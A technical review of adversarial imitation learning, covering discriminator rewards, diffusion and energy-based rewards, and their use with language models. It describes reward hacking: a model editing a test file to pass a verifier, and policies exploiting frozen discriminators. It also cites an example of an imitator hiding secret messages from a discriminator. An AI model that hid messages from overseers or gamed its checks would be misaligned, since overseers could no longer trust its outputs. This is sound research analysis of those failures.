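Updating the discriminator can correct only the differences it can detect. If its input is images from one camera, an ideal discriminator's reward depends only on how often each image appears under the policy and under the expert. Once those frequencies match, the reward is flat, even if the robot is doing something different behind an object. A policy that holds the hand between the camera and a ball, as in the 2017 experiment with human judges, could keep its reward however often the discriminator was retrained, if the images looked the same as those of a real grasp.

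Christiano's proposals make this requirement explicit. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* assumes that the discriminator can learn to tell success from failure. If the human always succeeds, a policy that such a discriminator can't distinguish from the human must also succeed. This guarantee fails without the assumption. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of an AI system that imitates a human's photos of cat drawings but hides secret messages in them, which the discriminator can't penalise if it can't find them.

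Making the discriminator more capable than the policy may not be enough. Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers a policy that solves a Sudoku puzzle and outputs only part of the solution. A smarter judge could solve the puzzle too, but if the puzzle has many solutions, the judge might still not know whether the policy's output belongs to one of them. The judge lacks information that the policy gained while producing the answer.

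One reply is to give the judge access to the policy's reasoning, but then the judge has to understand how the policy works internally. A commenter on *Informed oversight* points out that the Sudoku and picture examples differ. The Sudoku solver can prove its answer is good by showing the full solution, and a reward could encourage it to do so. There is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message, only that it contains one, so someone needs a reason to look for the message.

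*Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes an alternative without a discriminator, called "retrodiction". The imitator outputs a probability distribution over answers and is scored by the log probability it gave to the human's actual answer, so hiding messages brings no benefit. However, this method may be much harder to compute, and the score doesn't show how good the imitation is in absolute terms. By contrast, a discriminator can use the fact that humans always solve Sudoku puzzles to easily detect an imitator that can't.

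Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the most important differences between an imitator and a human would be easy to see. No human has ever taken total control of humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. But their argument is about advanced supervised learners that imitate humans well, not policies trained on a discriminator's reward. It also covers only extreme outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a policy that drops one in ten objects where the camera can't see.

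Even a discriminator that detects every difference between the policy and the expert can reward the wrong behaviour if the policy can't match the expert. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can fail just as the person does. Stacking this slowly never appears in the demonstrations, so the ideal discriminator output D for it is 0, and so is its reward under GAIL's formula. If the robot always fails, D for a failure is 0.05/1.05 = 0.048, which earns a reward of 0.05. The robot therefore gets the most reward by failing every time. Retraining the discriminator doesn't help, because its output is already correct.

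Christiano proposes changing the demonstrations. In "meeting halfway", the person still has to complete the task but also tries to get the discriminator to classify them as the robot. A person who sees that the discriminator recognises humans by their speed would start stacking slowly, and the robot could then imitate a successful demonstration. This could also remove some artefacts from demonstrations. For example, if a discriminator for a video game learns that only humans collect stars, the human player stops collecting them. The method requires a discriminator whose criteria people can understand and a person who can act within the robot's limits. It has not been tested in experiments.

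### How to detect exploitation when the reward moves

Comparing the learned reward with the true score can reveal over-optimisation when the reward model is fixed. The comparison is unsuitable for a discriminator because the meaning of its reward changes every round. Under GAIL's formula, for example, a perfect imitator averages 0.69 per step, but so does any policy under an untrained discriminator. If the average rises, the policy may have improved or the discriminator may have become worse.

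The task's own return is the clearest alternative when a simulator provides it. Plotting it throughout training shows declines and cycles that a final score would not. The return doesn't measure imitation, though, as the scores on Asterix showed.

A distance between the policy's rollouts and demonstrations, such as the Wasserstein distance that Chirra and colleagues used in their search, measures imitation more directly and stays comparable between rounds. It should be calculated on demonstrations the discriminator never trained on, because a policy could match the memorised ones and still differ from the expert elsewhere. Calculating the same distance between two sets of expert demonstrations shows how small a value is realistic. But the distance depends on how the features are scaled, and a small movement that decides whether a grasp succeeds may hardly affect it.

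Training a fresh discriminator on each saved policy avoids having to choose a distance. Each new network starts from the same initial weights and trains for the same time, so their accuracies on held-out data can be compared. If half the data comes from the expert, an accuracy of 50% means that the network did not learn to tell the policy from the expert. In the two-action example, the best possible accuracy is 60% for the 50/50 policy and 65% for the policy that always picks A, so the second is worse by this test. If the discriminator from training gives the policy high scores but a fresh one easily separates it from the expert, the policy has probably exploited an error in the original discriminator.

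This test needs enough data to detect small differences. With 500 independent test examples, chance moves the accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and it moves it by more if the examples are neighbouring steps of a rollout, which are strongly correlated. A fresh discriminator with the same inputs also has the same blind spots, so it should receive information that the original lacked, such as a second camera angle. Discriminators saved from earlier rounds can easily be used to check for forgetting. If an old discriminator gives low scores to behaviour of the current policy that the current discriminator rewards, the policy may have returned to an old exploit.

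Human inspection can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, such as a robot that stands still in a walking pose. But people who watch only the discriminator's camera view can make the same mistake as the discriminator.

### Choosing settings without a true reward

Researchers also have to choose the learning rates, penalties and stopping point, and in most published experiments they do so using the simulator's true reward. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues objected in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021) that this is unrealistic, since anyone who had that reward could train the policy on it directly. They tested several proxies for the reward with more than 10,000 agents in nine environments. The imitation algorithms were sensitive to their settings, but using a proxy often led to good enough settings.

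The gradient penalty's tolerance of different learning rates matters less if a proxy can often replace the true reward for tuning, although every proxy may fail on some tasks. Picking the best of many runs by a proxy is also a form of best-of-n selection, so it can favour a run whose proxy score overstates its true performance. A second set of held-out demonstrations, used only for the final evaluation, would reveal runs that merely fit the first set well.

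Arulkumaran and Lillrank automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in a single set-up, so their comparison is fairer than one between separately tuned methods. They found that GAIL can be difficult to apply, partly because adversarial training is unstable, and their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

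## Do rewards from diffusion, energy and support models behave better?

Several groups have tried to give the reward a better shape by replacing the classifier with a model of the expert's data. A binary classifier's output can jump at the boundary between expert and policy data and be almost flat away from it. A model of the expert's data might instead measure how far a state-action pair is from anything the expert did.

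Some of these methods still train the reward against the policy, as GAIL does. Others train it on the demonstrations alone and freeze it before the policy starts to learn. Freezing the reward removes the adversarial loop, but it also means that retraining can no longer correct the reward's errors.

### How a denoising error becomes a reward

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from data. Training mixes a data point x with random noise ε to give √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, where a is the share of the data that remains, and the network learns to predict ε. The denoising error L, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, is usually small for points that resemble the training data and larger for others.

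Take the robot whose expert always holds its joint at 0.50. A network that denoises the expert's data perfectly has an error of

$$L(y) = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(y-0.50)^2$$

for a joint angle y. With a at 0.5, the error is 0.040 at an angle of 0.30 and 0.036 at 0.31, so the policy can tell which way to move. A narrow spike at 0.50 gives it no such information.

DiffAIL, an early method of this kind, turns the error into the score e^(−L). Lai, Wang and colleagues, in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object that a single error doesn't clearly separate expert from policy data. Their method, DRAIL, gives the network a label as an extra input and computes two errors for each pair, L⁺ with the label "expert" and L⁻ with the label "policy". The discriminator and reward are

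$$D = \frac{e^{-L^+}}{e^{-L^+}+e^{-L^-}},\qquad r = \log D - \log(1-D) = L^- - L^+.$$

Lai and colleagues map the errors to a discriminator output D between 0 and 1 because rewards with a very wide range are hard to optimise. But their reward is the logit of D, which reverses this mapping, so the reward is again a difference between two errors with no upper limit.

That difference no longer measures distance from the expert. Suppose the policy always holds the joint at 0.30 and the network denoises both expert and policy data perfectly. With a at 0.5, the reward is linear in the joint angle y, at 0.4(y − 0.40). It is −0.04 at the policy's angle, 0.04 at the expert's and 0.12 at 0.70. Until the next discriminator update, the policy can earn more reward by moving past the expert's angle. Any frozen logit causes the same overshoot, whereas DiffAIL's score would peak at the expert's angle of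 0.50.

DRAIL trains its network with the usual classification loss, not a denoising loss. The classification loss depends only on the difference between the errors. Errors of 0 and 2 give the same D as errors of 5 and 7, so L⁺ need not accurately measure resemblance to the expert. An ideal DRAIL discriminator has the same logit as an ideal GAIL discriminator, so any advantage must come from how the diffusion network interpolates between a limited number of data points.

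DRAIL also adds randomness to the reward, because it estimates each denoising error from a single random draw of the diffusion noise and its strength. The same state-action pair can therefore get different rewards. DRAIL's reward is the logit, which is linear in the errors, so this variation averages out. GAIL's reward is a convex function of the logit, so the same variation would raise its average slightly.

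### How well does DRAIL work with few demonstrations?

Lai and colleagues tested DRAIL on six simulated tasks with five random seeds each: a maze, pushing a block with a robot arm, rotating a block in a robot hand, guiding a four-legged robot to a goal, walking on two legs, and driving a car from images. DRAIL matched or beat the best comparison method on every task and beat DiffAIL on five of the six.

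The differences were largest when demonstrations were scarce. With a single walking trajectory of 1,000 steps, DRAIL kept a return above 4,500, while the other methods' returns dropped sharply or fluctuated. With about a tenth of the block-pushing data, DRAIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the other adversarial methods less than 50%.

Lai and colleagues also doubled the random variation in the arm's starting states and goals, which shifted them away from the demonstrations. DRAIL still succeeded more than 95% of the time. Diffusion Policy, which clones the expert's actions with a diffusion model, succeeded 79% of the time. DiffAIL averaged 41%, with a standard deviation of 48 points because some runs failed completely.

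"Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning" compares the reward landscapes of GAIL and DRAIL on a toy problem with one state variable and one action, in which the expert's actions follow a broken sine wave. GAIL's discriminator output was high in a narrow band around the demonstrations and gave little guidance elsewhere, while DRAIL's fell gradually with distance from the wave. The plots are direct evidence that DRAIL's discriminator is smoother, but they show its output, D, and the policy trains on the logit of D, which can be much steeper. The paper also compares DRAIL with plain GAIL, not with GAIL plus a gradient penalty, which would have smoothed the landscape with less computation.

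DRAIL and GAIL differ in both the discriminator and the reward formula, since GAIL used its usual positive formula and DRAIL used the plain logit. The positive formula can reward delay on tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Training an ordinary classifier with the logit reward, or DRAIL with GAIL's formula, would separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the formula.

Results were more mixed in a later experiment by another group. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, ran DRAIL and several other methods on six tasks with four seeds each. DRAIL's average was higher than GAIL's on five tasks. On the sixth, rotating a block in a robot hand, DRAIL succeeded 78% of the time and GAIL 93%, but the gap is only about as large as its standard error. The information bottleneck, which limits what an ordinary discriminator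 can learn about its input, beat DRAIL on two tasks. On one of these, picking up a block with a robot arm, it succeeded 85% of the time and DRAIL 71%.

Given 1,000 steps of walking demonstrations, DRAIL achieved a return of 1,459 in this experiment, less than a third of what Lai and colleagues reported for the same amount of data. The two groups may have used different experts, training lengths or settings. Because two tests of the same method can differ by a factor of three, a new method's lead in its own paper is weak evidence that it is better.

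The plain logit failed on Hopper and Walker2d in Wang's experiments, probably because early in training it encourages the robot to fall. DRAIL uses the same formula but averaged 3,183 on Hopper and 3,123 on Walker2d. It may avoid the problem because its discriminator is less certain early in training, which would make its logits less negative. Plotting the logits would test this.

### Flow matching

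Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FM-IRL*, replaced the diffusion model with flow matching, and the 2026 paper developed the idea into a method called FA-OPD. Flow matching draws a noise point x₀ and a data point x₁, picks a random position on the straight line between them, and trains a network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. The squared error of this prediction plays the role of the denoising error. As in DRAIL, the network computes it once with each label, and FA-OPD's reward is

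$$r = \frac{\text{error}_{\text{policy}} - \text{error}_{\text{expert}}}{\tau},$$

with a temperature τ of 0.1. FM-IRL uses the same formula without τ.

Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 pushes D closer to 0 or 1, although the 2026 paper describes the temperature as a way to keep D from getting stuck there. If the errors differ by 1, D is 0.73 without the temperature and 0.99995 with it. The reward is the logit, so the temperature just multiplies it by ten.

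The paper's theory has a related problem. It shows that if the network fits both data distributions, the reward is 2/τ (here 20) times the log of the ratio between expert and policy visits. An ideal classifier's logit is that log ratio itself, so a network can't satisfy both conditions unless the ratio is 1. The argument that the reward inherits the accuracy of a well-fitted flow model therefore doesn't apply to a network trained as a classifier.

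FA-OPD's results are strong. The table shows average returns on Walker2d for different numbers of demonstration steps.

| Method | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 903 | 1,159 | 1,276 | 965 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1,573 | 1,896 | 2,174 | 2,468 |
| DRAIL | 1,459 | 1,692 | 2,947 | 3,067 |
| FA-OPD | 3,027 | 3,635 | 3,813 | 4,369 |

FA-OPD still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the block-rotating task when the variation in starting states and goals was 1.5 times the original. On the block-picking task, its success rate barely fell even with the largest variation, whereas DRAIL's dropped sharply once the variation exceeded 1.25 times the original.

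FA-OPD's results can't be attributed to its reward alone. Its flow model also generates an expert-like action at every state the policy visits, and the policy is penalised for deviating from that action. Without this penalty, the policy learned more slowly and performed worse on the block-picking task. The comparison with DRAIL is therefore between a reward combined with action targets and a reward alone.

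Wan and colleagues added such a penalty to FM-IRL because they were concerned that an expressive discriminator can easily overfit the demonstrations and give misleading rewards on unfamiliar states. This is the weakness that generative discriminators are supposed to remove.

Both papers also test imperfect experts on Walker2d. With an expert whose return was 1,966, the policy reached 2,093, well above the two cloning methods. With a very poor expert, whose return was 265, it reached only 99, and both cloning methods did better. The two papers report identical numbers for FM-IRL and FA-OPD, to two decimal places, although they describe different penalties and only one describes a temperature. The second table therefore doesn't count as a replication of the first.

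### Auto-encoders and noisy demonstrations

An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the squared reconstruction error, AE, as the basis of the reward:

$$r = \frac{1}{1+\text{AE}}.$$

Training lowers the auto-encoder's reconstruction error on the expert's state-action pairs and raises it on the policy's. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ordinary discriminator can tell the expert's pairs from the policy's by minor differences, while an auto-encoder has to reconstruct the whole pair.

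The reward falls slowly as the error grows. At an error of 9 it is still 0.1, whereas DiffAIL's e^(−L) is about 0.0001. A poor policy therefore gets a clearer signal, but also a larger survival bonus.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method, AEAIL, on six simulated robots, using clean demonstrations and demonstrations with added random noise. On a scale where the expert scores 1, AEAIL averaged 0.921 with clean data, compared with 0.83 for the best comparison method. With noisy data, AEAIL averaged 0.813, and the best comparison method scored 0.539.

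If only the demonstrations contained the noise, the classifier may have used it to recognise the expert. An auto-encoder can't reproduce random noise after compressing its input, so it may reconstruct a clean movement more easily than the noisy recording of it. This would explain why the gap was so much larger with noisy data.

AEAIL's training objective is a version of the Wasserstein distance. Replacing it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave nearly the same results, so the benefit seems to come from the reconstruction error rather than the choice of distance. Survival bias may also have contributed. AEAIL lost to a comparison method on Hopper and HalfCheetah with clean data and on Swimmer with noisy data, and HalfCheetah and Swimmer episodes don't end early because of falls.

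### Turning peaks into slopes with noise

In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) train the reward before the policy, without using the policy's data. Their network learns an energy function, which they define to be higher closer to the expert's data.

Adding noise to the demonstrations gives this function a slope. If the expert always holds the joint at 0.50, its data form a single spike. Noise with standard deviation σ spreads the spike into a bell curve. The slope of the curve's logarithm at an angle y is (0.50 − y)/σ², which always points towards the expert's angle.

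The noise has to be wide enough for some noisy samples to fall where the policy is. With σ at 0.1, about 2% of them fall below 0.30, so the network has training examples of the slope there. With σ at 0.01, practically none do, and the slope at 0.30 depends on how the network extrapolates.

Too much noise erases important detail. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle at position 0.2 and the other half at 0.8. Noise spreads each group into a bell curve, and once σ reaches 0.3, the two curves merge into one that peaks at 0.5, where the obstacle is. Diwan and colleagues therefore train on 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01. In what they call annealing, the policy starts at the highest level, moves to a lower one when its average reward has risen enough, and goes back a level if the reward drops.

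The energy at noise level σ is e(x)/σ, where e is one network that doesn't take σ as an input. This formula is meant to cover all noise levels with little data, but it means that moving to the next level just multiplies the reward by about 1.17 everywhere. That doesn't narrow any peak or change which of two movements earns more.

The useful slopes come from training on all the noise levels together. If a training example is the data point plus σ times a standard noise vector, the target for e's gradient is the negative of that noise vector, whatever σ is. In d dimensions, the length of this target is about √d. Around an isolated data point, e therefore falls away from a peak with roughly the same slope at every distance the noise reaches.

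The experiments fit this reading. Annealing made no clear difference for walking or running compared with a fixed level. For a one-legged crane pose, it reduced the average error in the body's position from 1.38 to 0.94 metres, but the fixed-level runs varied so much that the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.

Diwan and colleagues also report that the reward often drops when the level changes late in training. They suggest that the narrower energy function is poorly defined for some of the policy's movements. A change of scale is a simpler explanation, because the same network supplies the energy at every level. If the network's outputs are negative, multiplying them by 1.17 lowers the reward immediately.

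### Does a fixed energy reward imitate better?

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), an adversarial method that also learns from states without actions and uses a gradient penalty. Both methods trained a simulated humanoid on motion-capture clips, with five runs per method. The table gives the average error in the body's position, in metres.

| Motion | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
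|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR kept up with AMP with many clips but fell behind with only one. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the expert's whole distribution, while AMP's discriminator only has to tell two sources apart. Lai and colleagues found the opposite for DRAIL, whose lead was largest when data was scarce. DRAIL trains against the policy, so the policy's data also shapes its reward. In the later Walker2d test, however, DRAIL's lead over GAIL was larger with more demonstrations.

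NEAR's movements were smoother than AMP's on most tasks. In walking, NEAR's jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) was 361 m/s³, compared with 736 for AMP and 130 for the expert. NEAR's reward also combined well with a reward for reaching a target. When the humanoid had to run to the target, NEAR's average task return was 1.74 and AMP's was −0.15.

Diwan and colleagues plotted the rewards learned by NEAR and AMP in a two-dimensional maze. NEAR's reward sloped smoothly towards the expert's L-shaped route and stayed the same throughout training. AMP's was uneven and changed as the policy changed. This change is how a discriminator withdraws reward from behaviour that the policy overuses, so it is not in itself a defect. But AMP's performance on a walking task also fluctuated and at one point got markedly worse, which fits their argument that a changing reward makes learning unstable.

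With both methods, the policy can get stuck when the demonstrations contain the same movement in both directions. It could earn a high reward by rocking between two poses, because each step resembles one in the demonstrations. Retraining AMP's discriminator doesn't help much here if it takes only one transition at a time as input.

### Why a fixed reward can stall

Random expert distillation estimates the expert's support, which is the set of state-action pairs that the expert visits at all. It starts with a network whose weights are random and never change. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on the expert's data. The two usually agree near that data and disagree elsewhere, so the reward is

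$$r = e^{-k\,\cdot\,\text{error}},$$

where the error is the squared difference between their outputs and k is a constant. The reward is close to 1 on the support and close to 0 far from it.

Blondé and colleagues found that agents trained this way stalled before they reached the expert's level. Near the expert, all rewards were almost equal, and agents could collect them just by staying alive. Suppose a clumsy gait earns 0.95 per step and the expert's gait earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a clumsy robot that never falls gets a return of 95, while a robot with the expert's gait that falls after 100 steps gets only 63. Avoiding falls therefore raises the return much more than improving the gait does.

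A discriminator can escape this plateau because each update trains it on whatever still separates the policy from the expert. If the only remaining difference is a clumsy gait, the discriminator can turn it into a larger difference in reward, but the same process also makes it respond to artefacts.

Fixed rewards don't have to cause the stall. NEAR's tent-shaped reward still slopes near the data. NEAR also subtracts the policy's recent average reward from each new reward before squashing the result, so the reward the policy receives isn't strictly fixed. A policy that stays alive without improving on that average earns about zero. But a steeper fixed reward still peaks at an extreme, so a policy can earn the most by repeating only the expert's most typical behaviour.

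Support-weighted adversarial imitation learning (SAIL) multiplies a fixed support reward by a discriminator reward. Near the demonstrations, the support reward is almost constant, so differences in reward come mainly from the discriminator. Farther away, the support reward is small and shrinks the discriminator's errors. For example, if the discriminator wrongly gives an action a logit of 2, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 2.13, but multiplying by a support reward of 0.01 reduces this to 0.02.

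Multiplying the discriminator's reward by a support estimate only works if that reward is never negative. With the plain logit, a support estimate near zero would raise a reward of −5 to almost zero, making unfamiliar behaviour more attractive. The support estimate can also be wrong, and because it is fixed, retraining the discriminator doesn't correct it. If both factors are too high for an action, its reward falls only as the discriminator's factor falls.

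### Do these experiments measure exploitation?

The experiments on DRAIL, AEAIL, FA-OPD and NEAR measure success rates, returns or distance from the expert's movements, but not whether the learned reward keeps rising while imitation gets worse. A better final return may mean that the policy found fewer errors in the learned reward to exploit, but it could equally come from faster learning, a useful survival bonus or, in FA-OPD, the action targets.

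NEAR's evaluation comes closest to testing for reward over-optimisation. Diwan and colleagues ran each finished policy from several thousand starting poses and calculated the position error on only the 20 trajectories with the highest reward. These are the trajectories most likely to show whether a policy earns a high reward without imitating the expert. With many clips, their error was about the same as AMP's, so the behaviour with the highest reward was at least related to the expert's. However, selecting only these trajectories hides how the policy behaves from ordinary starting poses, and a single measurement at the end of training can't show whether performance peaked earlier.

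NEAR is also the easiest of these methods to test properly, because its energy network is fixed after pretraining. Multiplying out the noise level puts all the rewards from a run on one scale, so they can be plotted against the position error at every stage of training.

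## What happens when the imitator is a language model?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In adversarial imitation, the model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole response counts as one action. The demonstrations are responses written by people or generated by a stronger model. The discriminator takes the prompt and the finished response as input and outputs a single number.

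Each response therefore earns one reward, so a long response can't collect more just by containing more steps, and the survival bias of the control tasks disappears. But length can still be an artefact. If the model's answers tend to be shorter than the demonstrations, the discriminator can separate the two by length alone. It can use formatting and favourite phrases just as easily.

Most of the methods below update the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, often eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Adding a constant to every score therefore has no effect. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, so doubling every score has no effect either. This division enlarges small differences. If half the group scores 0.500 and the other half 0.501, the update is as strong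 as if the scores were 0 and 1. Once the policy matches the expert, the ideal reward is the same for every response, and the division amplifies whatever noise remains in the scores.

### Frozen and updated discriminators

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its written answers. Their method, GAD (generative adversarial distillation), shows the discriminator pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the teacher's answer scores $s_T$ and the student's $s_S$, the loss is

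$$-\log \sigma(s_T - s_S),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. The ideal score is an ideal discriminator's logit plus a constant for each prompt, which GRPO removes. GAD's reward is therefore AIRL's plain logit, up to scale.

To test whether the discriminator has to keep training, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its outputs. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student with it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were very unlike the teacher's. They report no sign of reward hacking over two passes through the data, about 1,600 steps, when the discriminator kept training alongside the student.

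The frozen discriminator could have caused this without making any error. Suppose the teacher's answers average 329 tokens and the student's 319, and both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200. The ideal logit is then 0.00025 × (length − 324). Although the student's answers are only slightly too short, the frozen reward keeps increasing with length even past the teacher's average.

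The updated discriminator didn't fully control length. The table shows average answer lengths on the main test set, where the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 329 | 320 | 395 |

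Ye and colleagues write that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution, but on this test set its answers are 11% to 36% longer than the original model's. They are also longer than the teacher's, which an ideal discriminator would penalise. The choice of checkpoint may be partly responsible, because Ye and colleagues picked the one that a GPT-4o judge scored highest among those with an acceptable response length. The judge was instructed to rate the level of detail, which could favour longer answers.

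GAD beat ordinary fine-tuning for all five students. The GPT-4o judge gave the 14B student 52.1 after GAD and 50.6 after fine-tuning, and gave the teacher 51.7. In nearly all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD more than half the time, so the evidence for the gain doesn't come only from GPT-4o.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GLARE*, found a similar contrast on a different task. Their model reads the first part of a meeting transcript and a question about what happens next, then writes the rest of the discussion. In each round, the current model writes several continuations, and the discriminator learns to rank the real one, with score $s^+$, above all of them:

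$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

With a single model-written continuation, this loss is the same as GAD's. The score is then the reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. When Huang and colleagues used a fixed reward model or a frozen discriminator instead, the policy increasingly exploited the reward and training collapsed. They give no performance figures for these runs.

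Huang and colleagues plot a margin, which is the score of the real continuation minus the highest score among the model's continuations. With a frozen discriminator the margin became strongly negative, while with an updated one it stayed closer to zero. They warn that the margin alone isn't enough to tell whether reward hacking took place. Even a perfect imitator would usually have a negative margin, because a real continuation would rank first only one time in eight against seven equally good ones.

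Human evaluators preferred GLARE to the fine-tuned model it started from 62% of the time for usefulness and 69% for human-likeness. Each figure comes from three people judging the same 50 examples. They often agreed, so the 150 judgements are equivalent to roughly 67 independent ones, and the 62% is only about two standard errors above chance. Evaluators preferred GLARE to the real continuations 28% of the time for usefulness and 17% for human-likeness.

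### A critic that compares two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the numerical score with a written verdict. Its method, RARO, uses one language model as both the policy and the discriminator, which the paper calls the critic. The critic writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

In the simplest version, the critic is given one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy". The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the policy receives 1 whenever the critic labels its answer "expert". An ordinary classifier's loss penalises false confidence, so its best output is a graded probability, but a critic rewarded only for accuracy does best by always choosing the more likely source. The policy's ideal reward is therefore a step function, equal to 1 where the logit is positive and 0 where it is negative. Once the policy matches the expert,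 the critic can do no better than chance, and the policy's reward is random.

RARO therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and adds a tie as a third option. In the best setting for the 1.5B model on mathematics, a tie gave the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. A critic with a 52% chance of picking the expert answer correctly would average 0.52 by choosing, so it gets more reward from a tie. When the two answers are equally good, the policy now gets a steady 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random.

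RARO nearly matched training with a true verifier on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. The model solved 54.4% of the puzzles with RARO, 57.7% with the verifier and 40.7% with fine-tuning on demonstrations. The gap was larger on harder mathematics, where a 7B model reached 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with the verifier.

Cai and colleagues also observed that, while the discriminator kept training, the policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies that fooled it, the failure Christiano warned about. To prevent this, they drew half of the discriminator's training examples from a replay buffer of all past answers. On mathematics, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 41.3% with the buffer. Without it, accuracy was 35.4%, no better than the 35.7% from fine-tuning.

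Removing the critic's written reasoning lowered accuracy to 35.9%, and showing it one answer at a time lowered it to 36.9%. The tie option and the shared model made smaller differences of 2.7 and 1.9 points, which could be due to chance because each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points.

Even with the replay buffer, training on poetry was unstable. The policy and critic rewards oscillated, and so did the validation score, although it rose overall. A GPT-5 judge preferred the final 7B model's poems to the expert's in 25% of comparisons, up from 5.9% with fine-tuning.

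### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

A verifier can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a programmer would want to read it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator to supply what the verifier misses. Each round of their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), works as follows:

1. **Sample and verify.** The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the verifier accepts or rejects each one.
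2. **Extract features.** The discriminator receives only selected features of a response. For code, this means removing the model's reasoning. For stories, another language model writes a short description of the plot, style and tone, and the discriminator reads the description in place of the story.
3. **Compute the reward.** An accepted response earns the discriminator's output, D, and a rejected one earns 0.
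4. **Train the discriminator.** The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's accepted responses. Half of the policy's examples are recent, and half are a random sample of everything accepted so far, which counters forgetting. The discriminator skips the update when it already classifies at least 80% of the latest batch correctly.
5. **Update the policy.** GRPO raises the reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

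Rejected responses never reach the discriminator because its score for them doesn't affect the reward. Its training can therefore focus on how correct answers differ from the demonstrations.

#### Why the reward is D itself

The choice of formula matters here because a rejected response earns 0. With the plain logit, an accepted response with D at 0.2 would earn −1.39, so the policy would earn more by producing a response that is rejected. This resembles the bias towards ending episodes early in control tasks. GAIL's formula is always positive but has no upper limit. Using D itself as the reward keeps it between 0 and 1, and accepted responses each earn 0.5 when they match the demonstrations.

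Damani and colleagues state that this reward minimises the Vincze-Le Cam divergence. Their proof makes the same mistake as the derivation of FAIRL by assuming that the discriminator adapts as the policy changes. If the discriminator stays fixed during the policy update, the reward that lowers this divergence is D², while D lowers one of the two halves of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Both rewards rise with the logit and have the same endpoint, so the mistake probably matters little in practice.

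#### Results on code and stories

VARL raised accuracy at fixing bugs in Python programs from 50% to 65%, about the same accuracy as training on the verifier alone achieved. The verifier-only model tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in its prompt not to, while the VARL model's edits were about as small as those of human programmers.

For stories, the verifier was a language model that judged whether the policy's story was better than a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as measured by a different judge. Training on the verifier alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less varied stories. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Since the win rate didn't fall, this loss of diversity isn't over-optimisation by the second judge's measure.

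Training on stories was more stable when the discriminator read extracted summaries instead of the full text. With the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. However, the model that writes the summaries is also the judge used in training, so the verifier and the discriminator may share blind spots.

#### Results with a flawed verifier

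The third task is the clearest test of over-optimisation. The model must solve a number puzzle and return its answer with an unchanged test file, but it can also pass the verifier by editing the test. Training on the verifier alone led the model to edit the test instead of solving the puzzle. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with a final cheating rate of 1%. Adding a KL penalty to verifier-only training did not prevent cheating. The model cheated in more than 96% of its responses at all three penalty weights, including zero.

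VARL's policy did start to cheat at around step 30, but the rate soon fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the policy's behaviour. The ideal discriminator shows how this could work. About 10% of the demonstrations also cheat, which gives these values of D:

| Share of accepted responses that cheat | D for cheating | D for an honest solution |
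|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.48 |

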